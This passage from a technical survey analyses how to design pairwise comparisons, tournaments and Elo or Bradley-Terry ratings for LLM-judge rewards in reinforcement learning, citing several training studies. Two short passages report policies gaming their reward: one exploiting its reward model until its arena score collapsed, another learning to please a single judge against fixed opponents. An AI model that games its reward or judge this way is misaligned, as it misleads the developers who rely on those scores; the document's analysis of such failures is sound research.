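The Mechanical Turk data fit the theory reasonably well. When Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers, comparing gave a lower squared error than scoring for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were almost equally noisy, scoring had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358).

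### Which pairs to compare

These calculations assume that the judge compares every pair equally often. To study other plans, Shah and colleagues treat the items as points in a graph and draw a line between any two that the judge compares. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the comparisons can't show how the quality of items in one piece relates to that of items in another. If the judge only compares responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form a separate piece, which is why Bradley-Terry scores have a different zero point for each prompt.

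Among connected graphs, the layout decides how errors build up. The researchers describe it with a matrix called the scaled Laplacian:

L = (1/n) · Σ x_i x_iᵀ

where the vector x_i has +1 for one of the items in comparison *i*, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how tightly the graph hangs together, and they prove that the total squared error is at most a constant times σ²d/(λ₂n).

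The table shows the effect for three ways of pairing eight answers, each with a budget of 56 comparisons. A complete graph pairs every answer with every other, a star pairs one pivot with the other seven, and a ring pairs each answer with two neighbours. The table gives the variance of an estimated gap as a fraction of the variance that a single comparison of nearly equal answers would leave.

| Plan | Comparisons per linked pair | λ₂ | Linked pair | Worst pair | Average over all pairs |
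|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 0.286 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Star | 8 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| Ring | 7 | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0.214 |

All three plans measure their linked pairs equally well. The complete graph has only two direct comparisons of A with B, but comparisons involving the six other answers also help estimate the gap between them. In the star, the gap between two ordinary answers is calculated by subtracting one measured gap from another, so the errors in both measurements add up. Answers on opposite sides of the ring are four steps apart, with two routes between them.

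At this size the star and the ring are about equally bad. With 64 answers, the star's average variance is still twice that of the complete graph, while the ring's is 11 times that of the complete graph. Shah and colleagues show that an expander, a sparse graph in which each item is compared with a few well-spread others, matches the complete graph up to a constant factor. In their test, 140 workers judged items under five plans. The complete graph did best, and a chain, a ring with one link missing, did worst.

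In training, using a pivot usually also means making fewer comparisons. With a pivot and 7 comparisons instead of 28, the average variance is seven times as high. A factor of 4 comes from making fewer comparisons and a factor of 1.75 from the layout. If the judge returns only a winner, one comparison per answer only sorts the other answers into better and worse than the pivot.

Choosing what to ask gets harder with rankings, because 100 answers can form 3.9 million different sets of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses a design method to select a small, informative collection of sets to show to people. It speeds up the selection by examining random candidate sets instead of all of them.

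### Learning a reward from rankings

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse how accurately a reward model can learn from comparisons and rankings, under two assumptions. The true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the prompt and answer, and people's choices follow Plackett-Luce. Real reward models usually adjust the features too. With *n* comparisons whose differences cover all the relevant features, the error in the learned weights θ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

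‖θ_learned − θ_true‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

Four times as much data halves the error. For a very lopsided pair, the constant γ equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is small, so such pairs slow learning here as well.

The small Σ on the left means that the bound measures error only in the directions in which the compared answers differed. A reward model can therefore satisfy the bound and still estimate the reward badly for an unfamiliar kind of answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with just four possible answers in which always choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the model learned from. They connect this failure to overoptimization. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

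Their other main result concerns rankings of *K* answers. Engineers can fit the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking, or split it into pairs and fit Bradley-Terry, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both methods converge on the true weights, but with enough data the first has the smaller variance. (For limited data their bound for whole rankings is actually worse, by a factor that grows with *K*, which they put down to a loose proof.)

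The theorem doesn't show how large the difference is. In the simplest case, where the answers are nearly equal and each has its own strength, the two formulas imply that splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings when each covers four answers and 14% more when each covers nine. OpenAI probably lost little by using pairs.

### Fitting scores or fitting differences

Developers who already have numerical scores sometimes convert them into pairwise comparisons, with conflicting results. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to explain when this should help. They cite experiments on mathematical reasoning and speech quality in which pairs worked better, experiments on Atari games in which neither method was consistently better, and an older study of ranking in which the better method depended on a technical setting of the model.

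They compare two ways of fitting a model *f* to the same scores. One minimises the squared error on each score:

(f(x, a) − r)²

The other takes two answers to the same prompt and minimises the squared error on the difference:

[ (f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′) ]²

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* and *a′* are answers, and *r* and *r′* are their scores. The key assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

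r_true(x, a) = f_true(x, a) + b(x)

The model can learn the first part. The second part, *b*(*x*), shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount and can be arbitrarily complicated. A judge that is stricter about poems than about emails would produce such a shift.

The first theorem covers a choice among *M* candidate models, trained on *N_x* prompts with several answers each and *N* answers in total. Leaving out constant factors, the squared error in the predicted differences between answers is at most

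scores: ε + [ (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N ] · log(M/δ)

differences: [ F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N ] · log(M/δ)

where *F* bounds the models' outputs, *R* bounds the observed scores and σ² is the noise in them. The term ε is the error of the best candidate model, and it remains however much data there is. It can be large purely because no candidate can reproduce *b*(*x*). Taking differences cancels *b*(*x*) and removes the term. It also lets extra answers per prompt reduce the error from large scores, where the other method needs extra prompts.

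Because an upper bound can't prove that one method is worse, Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the model fitted to scores leads to worse choices with high probability. In the same case, the model fitted to differences chooses perfectly with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as prompts are added.

When the reward model is a weighted sum of features, neither fitting scores nor fitting differences is always better. Suppose the reward is θ times a feature that equals 1 for common answers and 2 for a rare one. The score of any common answer reveals θ, but the difference between two answers reveals it only if one of them is the rare answer, so nearly all pairs are useless. In simulations without a prompt-level shift, fitting scores led to better choices in every run where the rare kind of answer appeared. As the shift grew, fitting differences became the better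 method.

Their experiment with language models used 1,000 prompts with 1,000 answers each, scored by three existing reward models. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and tested how well the scorers picked answers for the other 200. Differences were reliably better for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, differences reduced the loss from picking a worse answer by 10% to 24%. Few developers score that many answers per prompt.

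This doesn't require a judge that compares answers, since the trained scorer still scores one answer at a time. Subtracting each prompt's average error gives the same result as the difference loss without forming explicit pairs. GRPO already cancels *b*(*x*) from pointwise scores when it subtracts the group's mean, so it doesn't need pairwise judging to correct for a judge that is stricter on some prompts than others.

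### Where a model judge breaks the assumptions

The formulas assume independent errors. A judge that overrates long answers repeats that error in all seven of a long answer's comparisons, so the 28 comparisons in a group of eight provide much less information than calculated. Shah and colleagues also assume that the chance of A beating B is the same whichever answer comes first. This is false for a judge that favors one position.

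The assumption that quality can be measured on a single scale can also fail. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) gives an example with one policy designed for comfort and another for speed. A simple linear model fits the comparisons on each criterion separately, but not the overall preferences. People judging written answers face the same difficulty whenever they weigh accuracy against clarity or tone.

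Comparing every item with a single pivot relies more on the assumption of a common scale than comparing all pairs does. If A beats the pivot by a lot and B beats it by a little, we can conclude that A beats B only if the items share a common scale. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops the numerical scale and assumes only that the items have a consistent order. A connected comparison graph is then no longer enough to recover all the win probabilities. If a large share of the items are never compared with each other, as in a star graph, even unlimited comparisons of the other pairs can't recover them all in the worst case.

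The noise also depends on the format, so a noise level measured for one format can't be assumed for another. Shah and colleagues expect choices to get noisier as the number of options grows, and they cite advice to show people no more than seven. Language models can read far more than seven answers, but they may not rank them as carefully as they would compare two. They may also lack the advantage that humans have in comparing. A model that writes a separate assessment of each answer and then names the better one is close to the judge with two independent impressions, for which comparing does worse than scoring at an equal number of calls.

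Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. A developer can do the same with a few hundred groups of answers that experts have ranked, then compare the judge's accuracy in each format with the thresholds for calls and tokens. The developer needs to repeat these measurements during training, because the policy's answers change and the judge's noise may change with them.

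## Can a fraction of the comparisons rank a group of answers?

Comparing every pair of answers takes more comparisons than a ranking needs, because many of a consistent judge's verdicts follow from its earlier ones. Eight answers have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish only 32,768, so even a judge that never errs needs at least 16 in the worst case. A sorting method called merge insertion needs at most 16 comparisons for eight answers, while comparing every pair takes 28.

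The possible saving grows with the group. Sixteen answers take 46 comparisons instead of 120.

Finding only the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons, because each of the others has to lose at least once. In a knockout, finding the second-best then takes two more, because it must be one of the three answers that lost to the winner.

Sorting methods have drawbacks in training, though. Most of their comparisons depend on earlier results, so merge insertion needs about 12 successive rounds to rank eight answers, whereas all 28 pairs can be compared at once. A minimal sort also has no spare comparisons to catch a mistake, so if the judge gets an early one wrong, an answer can end up several places from where it belongs.

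### How much of the order an update needs

If the reward falls in equal steps from the best answer to the worst, GRPO gives the top four answers in a group of eight advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the bottom four the same values with a minus sign. Swapping any two neighbours in the ranking changes both their advantages by 0.44. But neighbours in the middle are usually closer in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best two of eight answers differ by 0.57 standard deviations on average and the middle two by 0.31, so swapping the middle two does about half as much harm.

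*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for coding agents in which software tests determine whether an attempt passes. The policy then compares its own failed attempts, and the better ones get a small bonus while the worse ones get a small penalty. Attempts that score within half a standard deviation of the mean get neither, which leaves out the middle two in a group of eight evenly spaced scores.

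The 14-billion-parameter model solved 31.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when it was trained on test results alone. Adding the comparisons raised this to 32.0% when every attempt's score counted and 32.6% when the middle scores were left out. Also softening the remaining scores raised it to 33.2%. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about one percentage point, so these differences are too small to show that leaving out the middle scores helps, though they suggest that it does little harm.

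The correlation between a design's advantages and those from the true order measures how well the design preserves the update. A correlation of 1 means the ideal update, and 0 means pure noise. The table gives approximate correlations for groups of eight in which each answer is compared with a few random groupmates and its reward is its number of wins.

| Opponents per answer | Comparisons | Judge never errs | Judge is right 75% of the time |
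|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 7 (all pairs) | 28 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Eight comparisons preserve most of the signal with a perfect judge but much less with the weaker one, because comparing all pairs also averages out that judge's mistakes.

A developer can make up for a weaker correlation by training on more groups, roughly in proportion to 1/correlation². With the 75% judge, about 2.5 groups with two opponents per answer match one group in which every pair is compared. This takes 20 comparisons instead of 28, but 20 rollouts instead of 8. With the perfect judge, switching to two opponents per answer saves about 16 comparisons and adds 4 rollouts. Sparse designs are more useful when the judge is accurate and rollouts take little compute.

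### Designs for a group of eight

Comparing one randomly chosen answer, the pivot, with each of the others in a group of eight takes 7 comparisons, which can all run in a single round. Aggarwal and colleagues run each comparison in both orders, which takes 14 calls to the judge. The pivot's reward is the average of 14 scores, while every other answer's is the average of two, so the pivot's reward is by far the most reliable in the group. If the judge names only a winner and the pivot is the best or worst answer, as it is in a quarter of groups, the comparisons can't separate the other seven.

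The pivot can instead be the policy's greedy answer, generated by always picking the most probable next token. A greedy answer should be unusually good or bad less often than a random one, but it may not be the best pivot. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds that a model's most probable answers aren't necessarily the most informative to compare. In its experiments, choosing the most informative pairs produced better policies than concentrating on probable answers. However, it studied comparisons collected before training, not a pivot in online training.

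A **ring** compares each answer with its two neighbours in a random circle. This takes 8 comparisons, also in a single round. Each answer wins zero, one or two comparisons, so there are many ties. Even with a perfect judge, an average of 2.7 answers win both their comparisons and tie for first.

In **single elimination**, winners advance and losers drop out, so eight players need 7 comparisons over three rounds. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (Pham Hoang Bao and Iida, 2016) covers all 40,320 ways to place the players in the bracket, assuming that the stronger player always wins. The best player always came first, but the second-best came second only 57% of the time. In one bracket out of seven, the two met in the first round, so the second-best shared last place with three others.

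Judging errors make this worse. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the best of eight answers wins the knockout in only 42% of groups and loses in the first round in 25%. *Tournament-GRPO* repeats the knockout with new random brackets to reduce the effect of bad luck.

**Seeded single elimination.** A preliminary ranking sets the bracket so that strong answers don't meet early, with first against eighth, second against seventh and so on. In sport, past results provide this ranking. New rollouts have none, so the software first compares one of them, the pivot, with all the others. For eight answers, the total is 14 comparisons in four rounds. Some are repeats, because the pivot has already been compared with every opponent it faces in the knockout.

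In **double elimination**, an answer drops out only after two losses. The standard bracket for eight answers takes 14 comparisons, or 15 if the final needs a replay, and at least six rounds. With a perfect judge, it always ranks the top two correctly, since the second-best answer can lose only to the best. Pham Hoang Bao and Iida analyse a shorter version with 10 matches, in which the second-best player comes second 79% of the time.

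In the **Swiss system**, no answer drops out, and each round pairs answers with similar records. Three rounds with eight answers take 12 comparisons. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, if the stronger player always wins, three rounds with eight players correctly identify the first and the last but not those in between. Three players finish with two wins and three with one, so the tie-break determines much of the order. The Buchholz score, a common tie-break, measures how well a player's opponents did, and the paper cites research on its weaknesses.

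Wu and colleagues use Swiss pairing with five rounds, which takes 20 comparisons for eight attempts, 29% fewer than comparing every pair. The schedule saves nothing in a group of six, where five rounds cover all 15 pairs. They fit Bradley-Terry strengths to the results instead of counting wins, so an attempt gets more credit for beating a strong opponent.

| Design, eight answers | Comparisons | Successive rounds | What stays uncertain with a perfect judge that names only winners |
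|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 7 | 1 | Order among answers on the same side of the pivot |
| Ring | 8 | 1 | Order of most answers that aren't neighbours |
| Single elimination | 7 | 3 | Every place below first |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 3 | The middle six places |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 4 | Most places below first |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 6–7 | Every place below second |
| Merge insertion | 16 | about 12 | Nothing |
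| All pairs | 28 | 1 | Nothing |

With a perfect judge, the pivot, the ring and single elimination all produce rankings that correlate with the true order at between 0.77 and 0.80, so at 7 or 8 comparisons the choice of design hardly matters by this measure. Three Swiss rounds reach about 0.91, slightly above the 0.88 for 12 random comparisons, which need only one round.

The extra rounds can take a lot of time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, a training run with one seven-call knockout per group took 60 hours. A run that compared all 28 pairs took 89 hours, and pointwise runs with eight calls averaged 11 hours. Longer prompts must explain part of the gap between the knockout and pointwise scoring, and waiting between rounds probably explains some of the rest.

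Studies of sports tournaments differ on which format ranks players best. *Tournament design* (2024), a review, reports that all-pairs tournaments usually recover the true order better than knockouts, and that early studies considered the Swiss system weak at this. But in simulations by Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, the Swiss system was the most accurate of the formats tested, especially for ranking all the players. Seeding helped only marginally unless the organisers already had an unrealistically good idea of the true order, and repeating the same pairing was a poor use of matches. The results may differ because of what the studies held equal, since a short Swiss tournament looks weak compared with a full all-pairs tournament but strong compared with other formats that use the same number of matches.

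### A test of five designs in training

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five designs in online training at Alibaba. They wanted to replace pointwise scores, which in their experience bunch together as the policy improves, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale up to 1. When they repeatedly scored the rollouts for one example query, each rollout's score varied randomly by about as much as the rollouts differed from one another.

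Their policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, plans trips with tools for searching places, routes, flights and trains. It first learned from 2,600 example rollouts and then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,626 other requests. For each comparison, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, read two complete rollouts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scored both. It then scored them again with their order swapped, and the software added up the scores. The tournament turned these results into a ranking, and the reward fell in equal steps from first place to last. The pivot was the greedy answer, which they call an anchor.

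All five designs used groups of eight. The test had 250 travel requests, 50 for each of five tasks. Two judges from different companies compared the policy's rollouts with those of a strong commercial model. Each score is the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the policy won. The last column averages the four tasks other than Search, which involves finding places near a given location.

| Design | Comparisons | Judge calls | All five tasks | Search | Other four tasks |
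|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination offers the best trade-off, because it performs nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. But its advantage over the other sparse designs comes entirely from one task, Search. On the other four tasks, all five designs are within 1.4 points of each other, and seeded elimination comes last. On those tasks, comparing each rollout with one anchor works as well as comparing every pair.

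With 250 requests, chance alone can move an overall score by about 5 points in either direction, which is as large as the gap between the anchor and all-pairs comparison. The differences on Search are too big to be explained by which requests were in the test, but they could come from chance variation in training, since Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins. Seeded elimination has some indirect support, because two other runs that used it also did well on Search. A run with groups of 16 scored 66.1, and a run that skipped the example rollouts peaked at 71. The anchor, Swiss and double-elimination designs have only one result each.

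The paper gives the number of comparisons as *N* log *N* for the Swiss system and 2*N* − 2 for seeded elimination, which suggests that Swiss needs more. But each Swiss round has only *N*/2 matches, so the actual number is (*N*/2) log₂ *N*. For eight rollouts, Swiss needs 12 comparisons and seeded elimination needs 14. For 16 rollouts, Swiss needs 32 and seeded elimination needs 30. Seeded elimination has a clear advantage only in larger groups.

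Seeded elimination makes each of its 14 comparisons in both orders, which takes 28 calls, enough to judge all 28 pairs once in a random order. Judging all pairs would need one round instead of four, and the random order would remove much of the order bias. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this option. Judging all pairs once would fit the finding by Sziklai and colleagues that new pairs are a better use of matches than repeats, although repeating a pair in reverse order also removes a bias that sports simulations don't include.

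### The gain over pointwise scoring

The gap between seeded elimination and pointwise scoring is much larger than any difference between tournament designs. On the travel test, seeded elimination scored 41.8, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at the policy's starting score of 16.4. GSPO, a related training algorithm, reached 17.2 with pointwise scores.

Several things besides the format could explain this gap. The pointwise judge used the same model and grading criteria as the pairwise judge, but was given only the final answer instead of the entire rollout. In the travel task, the pairwise judge's instructions gave the steps 60% of the weight and the answer 40%, and the final test also graded both. The comparison runs therefore trained on much of what the test measured, while the pointwise runs got no direct feedback on their searches and route planning. Qwen3-Max was the training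 judge and also one of the two test judges, which favours a policy that has learned what that model rates highly. The test verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so the gain probably isn't just an adaptation to one judge, but that agreement doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing answers and how much from judging the entire rollout.

The score of 41.8 also comes from groups of 16. The same method scored 32.5 with groups of eight and 20.8 with groups of two. A group of two allows only one distinct comparison, so that run's lead of about 4 points over the pointwise runs is within the margin of error. Going from eight to 16 rollouts raised the one-day trip planning score from 34.9 to 58.0, while the Search score fell slightly. Doubling the group size gives the tournament more answers to rank, but it also gives the policy twice as many rollouts to learn from at each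 step, so the gain can't all be attributed to the ranking.

On a second test, which asked for research reports based on web searches, seeded elimination won 64.3% of its comparisons and pointwise GRPO won 25.2%. These percentages exclude rollouts that never produced a valid answer, often because the model ran out of room for text. Seeded elimination produced a valid answer for 99% of requests, while pointwise GRPO did so for only 17%, down from 32% before reinforcement learning. Much of the practical gain therefore came from the policy finishing its reports. A pointwise judge should easily be able to give a missing report the lowest score, so the decline in the pointwise run suggests a problem with that setup rather than with scoring in general.

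The writing experiments come closest to a fair comparison, because the three public benchmarks grade the finished text. Seeded elimination averaged 80.3 points, pointwise GRPO 73.6 and the policy before reinforcement learning 72.2. But the judge in the seeded elimination run read the model's reasoning as well as its text, with 40% of the weight on the reasoning. A pointwise run whose judge read the same material would show how much of the 6.7-point lead comes from comparing answers.

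## What do Elo-style ratings assume, and do judges satisfy it?

Counting wins rewards answers fairly only if they all face equally strong opponents, and in a sparse design they often don't. An answer that loses one of its two comparisons may have lost to the best answer in the group or to the worst. Rating systems correct for this by giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players.

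### One match at a time

If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, Elo's formula for A's expected score, meaning its predicted chance of winning, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes to

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Chess usually uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, a study of Elo ratings for language models.

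Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, and if it loses, it drops 20.5. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Elo's expected score is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Each update moves the ratings a small step towards values that make the latest result more probable. So Elo shares the Bradley-Terry assumption that each player has a single strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. It also assumes that strengths change over time, so recent matches should count for more.

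That second assumption makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and play ten matches with K = 32. If A wins the first five and loses the last five, A ends at 1475 and B at 1525, although each won half. If A loses the first five and wins the last five, A ends at 1525 and B at 1475.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and replayed the same results in different orders. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, one pass through the matches gave stable ratings. When it won barely more than half, the two ratings kept crossing and settled only when averaged over about 100 orders. A large K made single passes less stable, but a very small K could rank the models wrongly. In a simulation where A narrowly beat B and B easily beat C, K = 1 left B 20 points above A even after averaging over 100 orders, because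 A played only B and its rating could climb only after B's had.

### All matches at once

The alternative is to fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results at once, so that their order doesn't matter. Chatbot Arena switched to this method in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the site's organisers, explains that the original Elo ratings varied considerably. The organisers had tried adjusting K and then averaging over 1,000 random orders. They switched because they had the entire match history, so they didn't need to update ratings after each match, and because most of the models never changed. The new ratings were very similar to the averaged Elo ratings but had more accurate confidence intervals.

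The switch also led the organisers to separate two versions of GPT-4 whose votes they had pooled, because a fixed strength can't describe a model that changes. The two versions' ratings differed by 49 points.

The answers in a training group don't change either, and the judge's verdicts all arrive within one step, so both of LMSYS's reasons apply. But if the judge compares every answer with every other, neither kind of rating adds much to a win count. The fitted strengths rank the answers in the same order as their win counts. A single Elo pass with a small K moves each rating almost in proportion to wins minus losses, so GRPO's advantages are nearly the same as with win rates. An answer that wins all its matches also has no finite best-fit strength, so developers have to add a penalty on extreme values.

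Ratings are more useful when answers face different opponents. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), each answer starts its comparisons as soon as it is finished, against opponents the software selects from those available. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the group size instead of its square. The method fits Bradley-Terry strengths because a raw win rate would depend on an answer's opponents as well as its quality.

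### A scale that outlasts the group

Unlike the average win rate within groups, a rating could show whether the policy is improving, provided that its answers are also compared with those of opponents that stay fixed throughout training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tracking a language model this way, using Elo scores from an internal arena kept separate from the training reward. The score peaked early and then collapsed under the first training recipe, as the policy exploited its reward model, but rose throughout training under the final recipe.

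An Elo rating has to track a policy that keeps changing. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents of known strength, the rating fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points even when the policy isn't changing. K = 4 reduces this to 19 points, but the rating then takes about 170 matches to catch up with most of a change. With 2,048 comparisons in a training step, the developer can avoid this trade-off by estimating the policy's strength from that step alone, to within about 8 points if the comparisons are independent.

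An individual answer has far fewer matches. After seven comparisons with evenly matched opponents of known strength, its rating still has a standard error of about 130 points, and a gap of that size means the better answer wins 68% of the time. The next training step can't add more comparisons for the same answer, because the policy will have written new ones by then. Elo's ability to track a player over time is therefore useful for rating policies but not for rating individual answers.

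The choice of opponents can also introduce error. Like Bradley-Terry strengths, Elo ratings have no fixed zero point, so nothing anchors the scale in a pool made up of the policy's own earlier versions. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents for board games, also reports that the ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly depending on which agents were in the tournament.

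Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, ran into trouble of this kind when they used ratings to choose training opponents. Their 7-billion-parameter policy competed against answers from three other models, which they had rated at 1400, 1700 and 2000 based on size and estimated ability. For each prompt, the software picked an opponent with probability proportional to

exp(−|R_policy − R_opponent| / T)

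so a small T favours opponents rated close to the policy. A judge compared the two answers, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

In their algorithm only the policy's rating changes after a match, so a wrong starting rating for an opponent is never corrected. A policy that beats both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated opponent 60% of the time would settle near 1470 against the first and near 2070 against the second, so its rating could rise by 600 points without any improvement.

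The run with T = 20 finished with the highest rating of the three settings, 2400. But at step 900 its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's, fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to a decline in the opponent the policy mostly faced by then, but that opponent can't have declined, because they had generated all the opponents' answers before training. More likely, the policy learned to write answers that one judge preferred to one fixed set of answers. The run with T = 200, which mixed the opponents more, avoided the drop.

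Choosing opponents by rating helped little overall. After 500 steps, the policy trained this way had the same AlpacaEval win rate, 51.2%, as one trained only against the 1700-rated model. Its length-corrected win rate was 2.5 points higher, but it scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

### Ratings as the reward

Elo ratings have also been used directly as rewards. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) lists a few early examples, including one that turned rankings of recorded behaviour into numerical rewards. The clearest case for language models is *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), whose 32-billion-parameter judge reasons at length before choosing between two answers. To train a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without an answer key, the researchers sampled eight answers per question, compared each with four others chosen at random from its group, and used the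 resulting Elo ratings as rewards. Accuracy rose steadily on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, but they tried no other reward in that setup, so the experiment can't show that Elo helped. Their sampling also took 32 comparisons per group, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

The same judge also picked the best of eight solutions to math problems. It picked a correct solution 90.3% of the time using Elo ratings and 90.0% of the time using a knockout tournament, which took far fewer comparisons.

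In *Voting with the Graph* (earlier titled *Taming the Judge*), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with Elo ratings and with plain win rates as rewards, using the same judge and five runs for each. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 52.0 with Elo and 51.6 with win rates, and an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 50.9 and 51.9. Neither reward is clearly better, as expected when the judge compares every pair.

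### Preferences that go in circles

Every rating also assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent with some order. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three preferences. Even if the judge picks the preferred answer in each pair 90% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three answers equal strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

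A cycle can show up only if the judge makes every comparison in it. A knockout can't reveal one, because a losing answer isn't compared again, and neither can comparing every answer with one pivot. Comparing all pairs checks every set of three, of which there are 56 in a group of eight. Single-number pointwise scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested pointwise methods that keep a distribution of possible scores, which can produce cycles in principle, and found hardly any.

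Statisticians have long used cycles to test human judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the practice to Kendall and Smith, who counted cycles of three. Three recent studies tested language models in the same way. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge responses to general instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions, and Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Liu and colleagues measure the "cycle incidence rate", the share of groups of four answers that contain at least one cycle.

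| Study | Judge | Answers in a set | Sets with a cycle | With coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 4–8% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 21–23% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 3 | 4.7% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 3 | 15.3% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
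| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges | 8 | 33–67% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the last row are high mostly because each document has 56 sets of three summaries, any of which could be cyclic. When Gupta and Kumar judged summaries for coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets were cyclic, but that was enough to put a cycle in a third to a half of the documents. A developer who trains on groups of eight can expect cycles often, even with a good judge, though each will usually involve only a few of the verdicts.

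Cycles are more common when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles 4.0% of the time for three models of clearly different ability and 8.5% of the time for three similar ones. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to position bias, but cycles remained after they had every pair judged in both orders.

### Removing the contradictions

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as random errors that the other verdicts can help locate. Their method has four steps:

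1. The judge compares all pairs. Each win becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and a tie adds no arrow.
2. The software looks for an order of the answers that contradicts as few arrows as possible.
3. It deletes the arrows that contradict this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Finding the best order is hard for large sets, so the method uses an approximation that takes less than a millisecond. Almost all the computing time still goes to the judge calls.

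Suppose a judge ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, except that it prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each. Deleting D's win over A breaks every cycle, and no other single deletion does. The rewards become +2, +1, −1 and −2, which restores the order. But if there are only three answers and they form a cycle, nothing indicates which verdict is wrong, and the method would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

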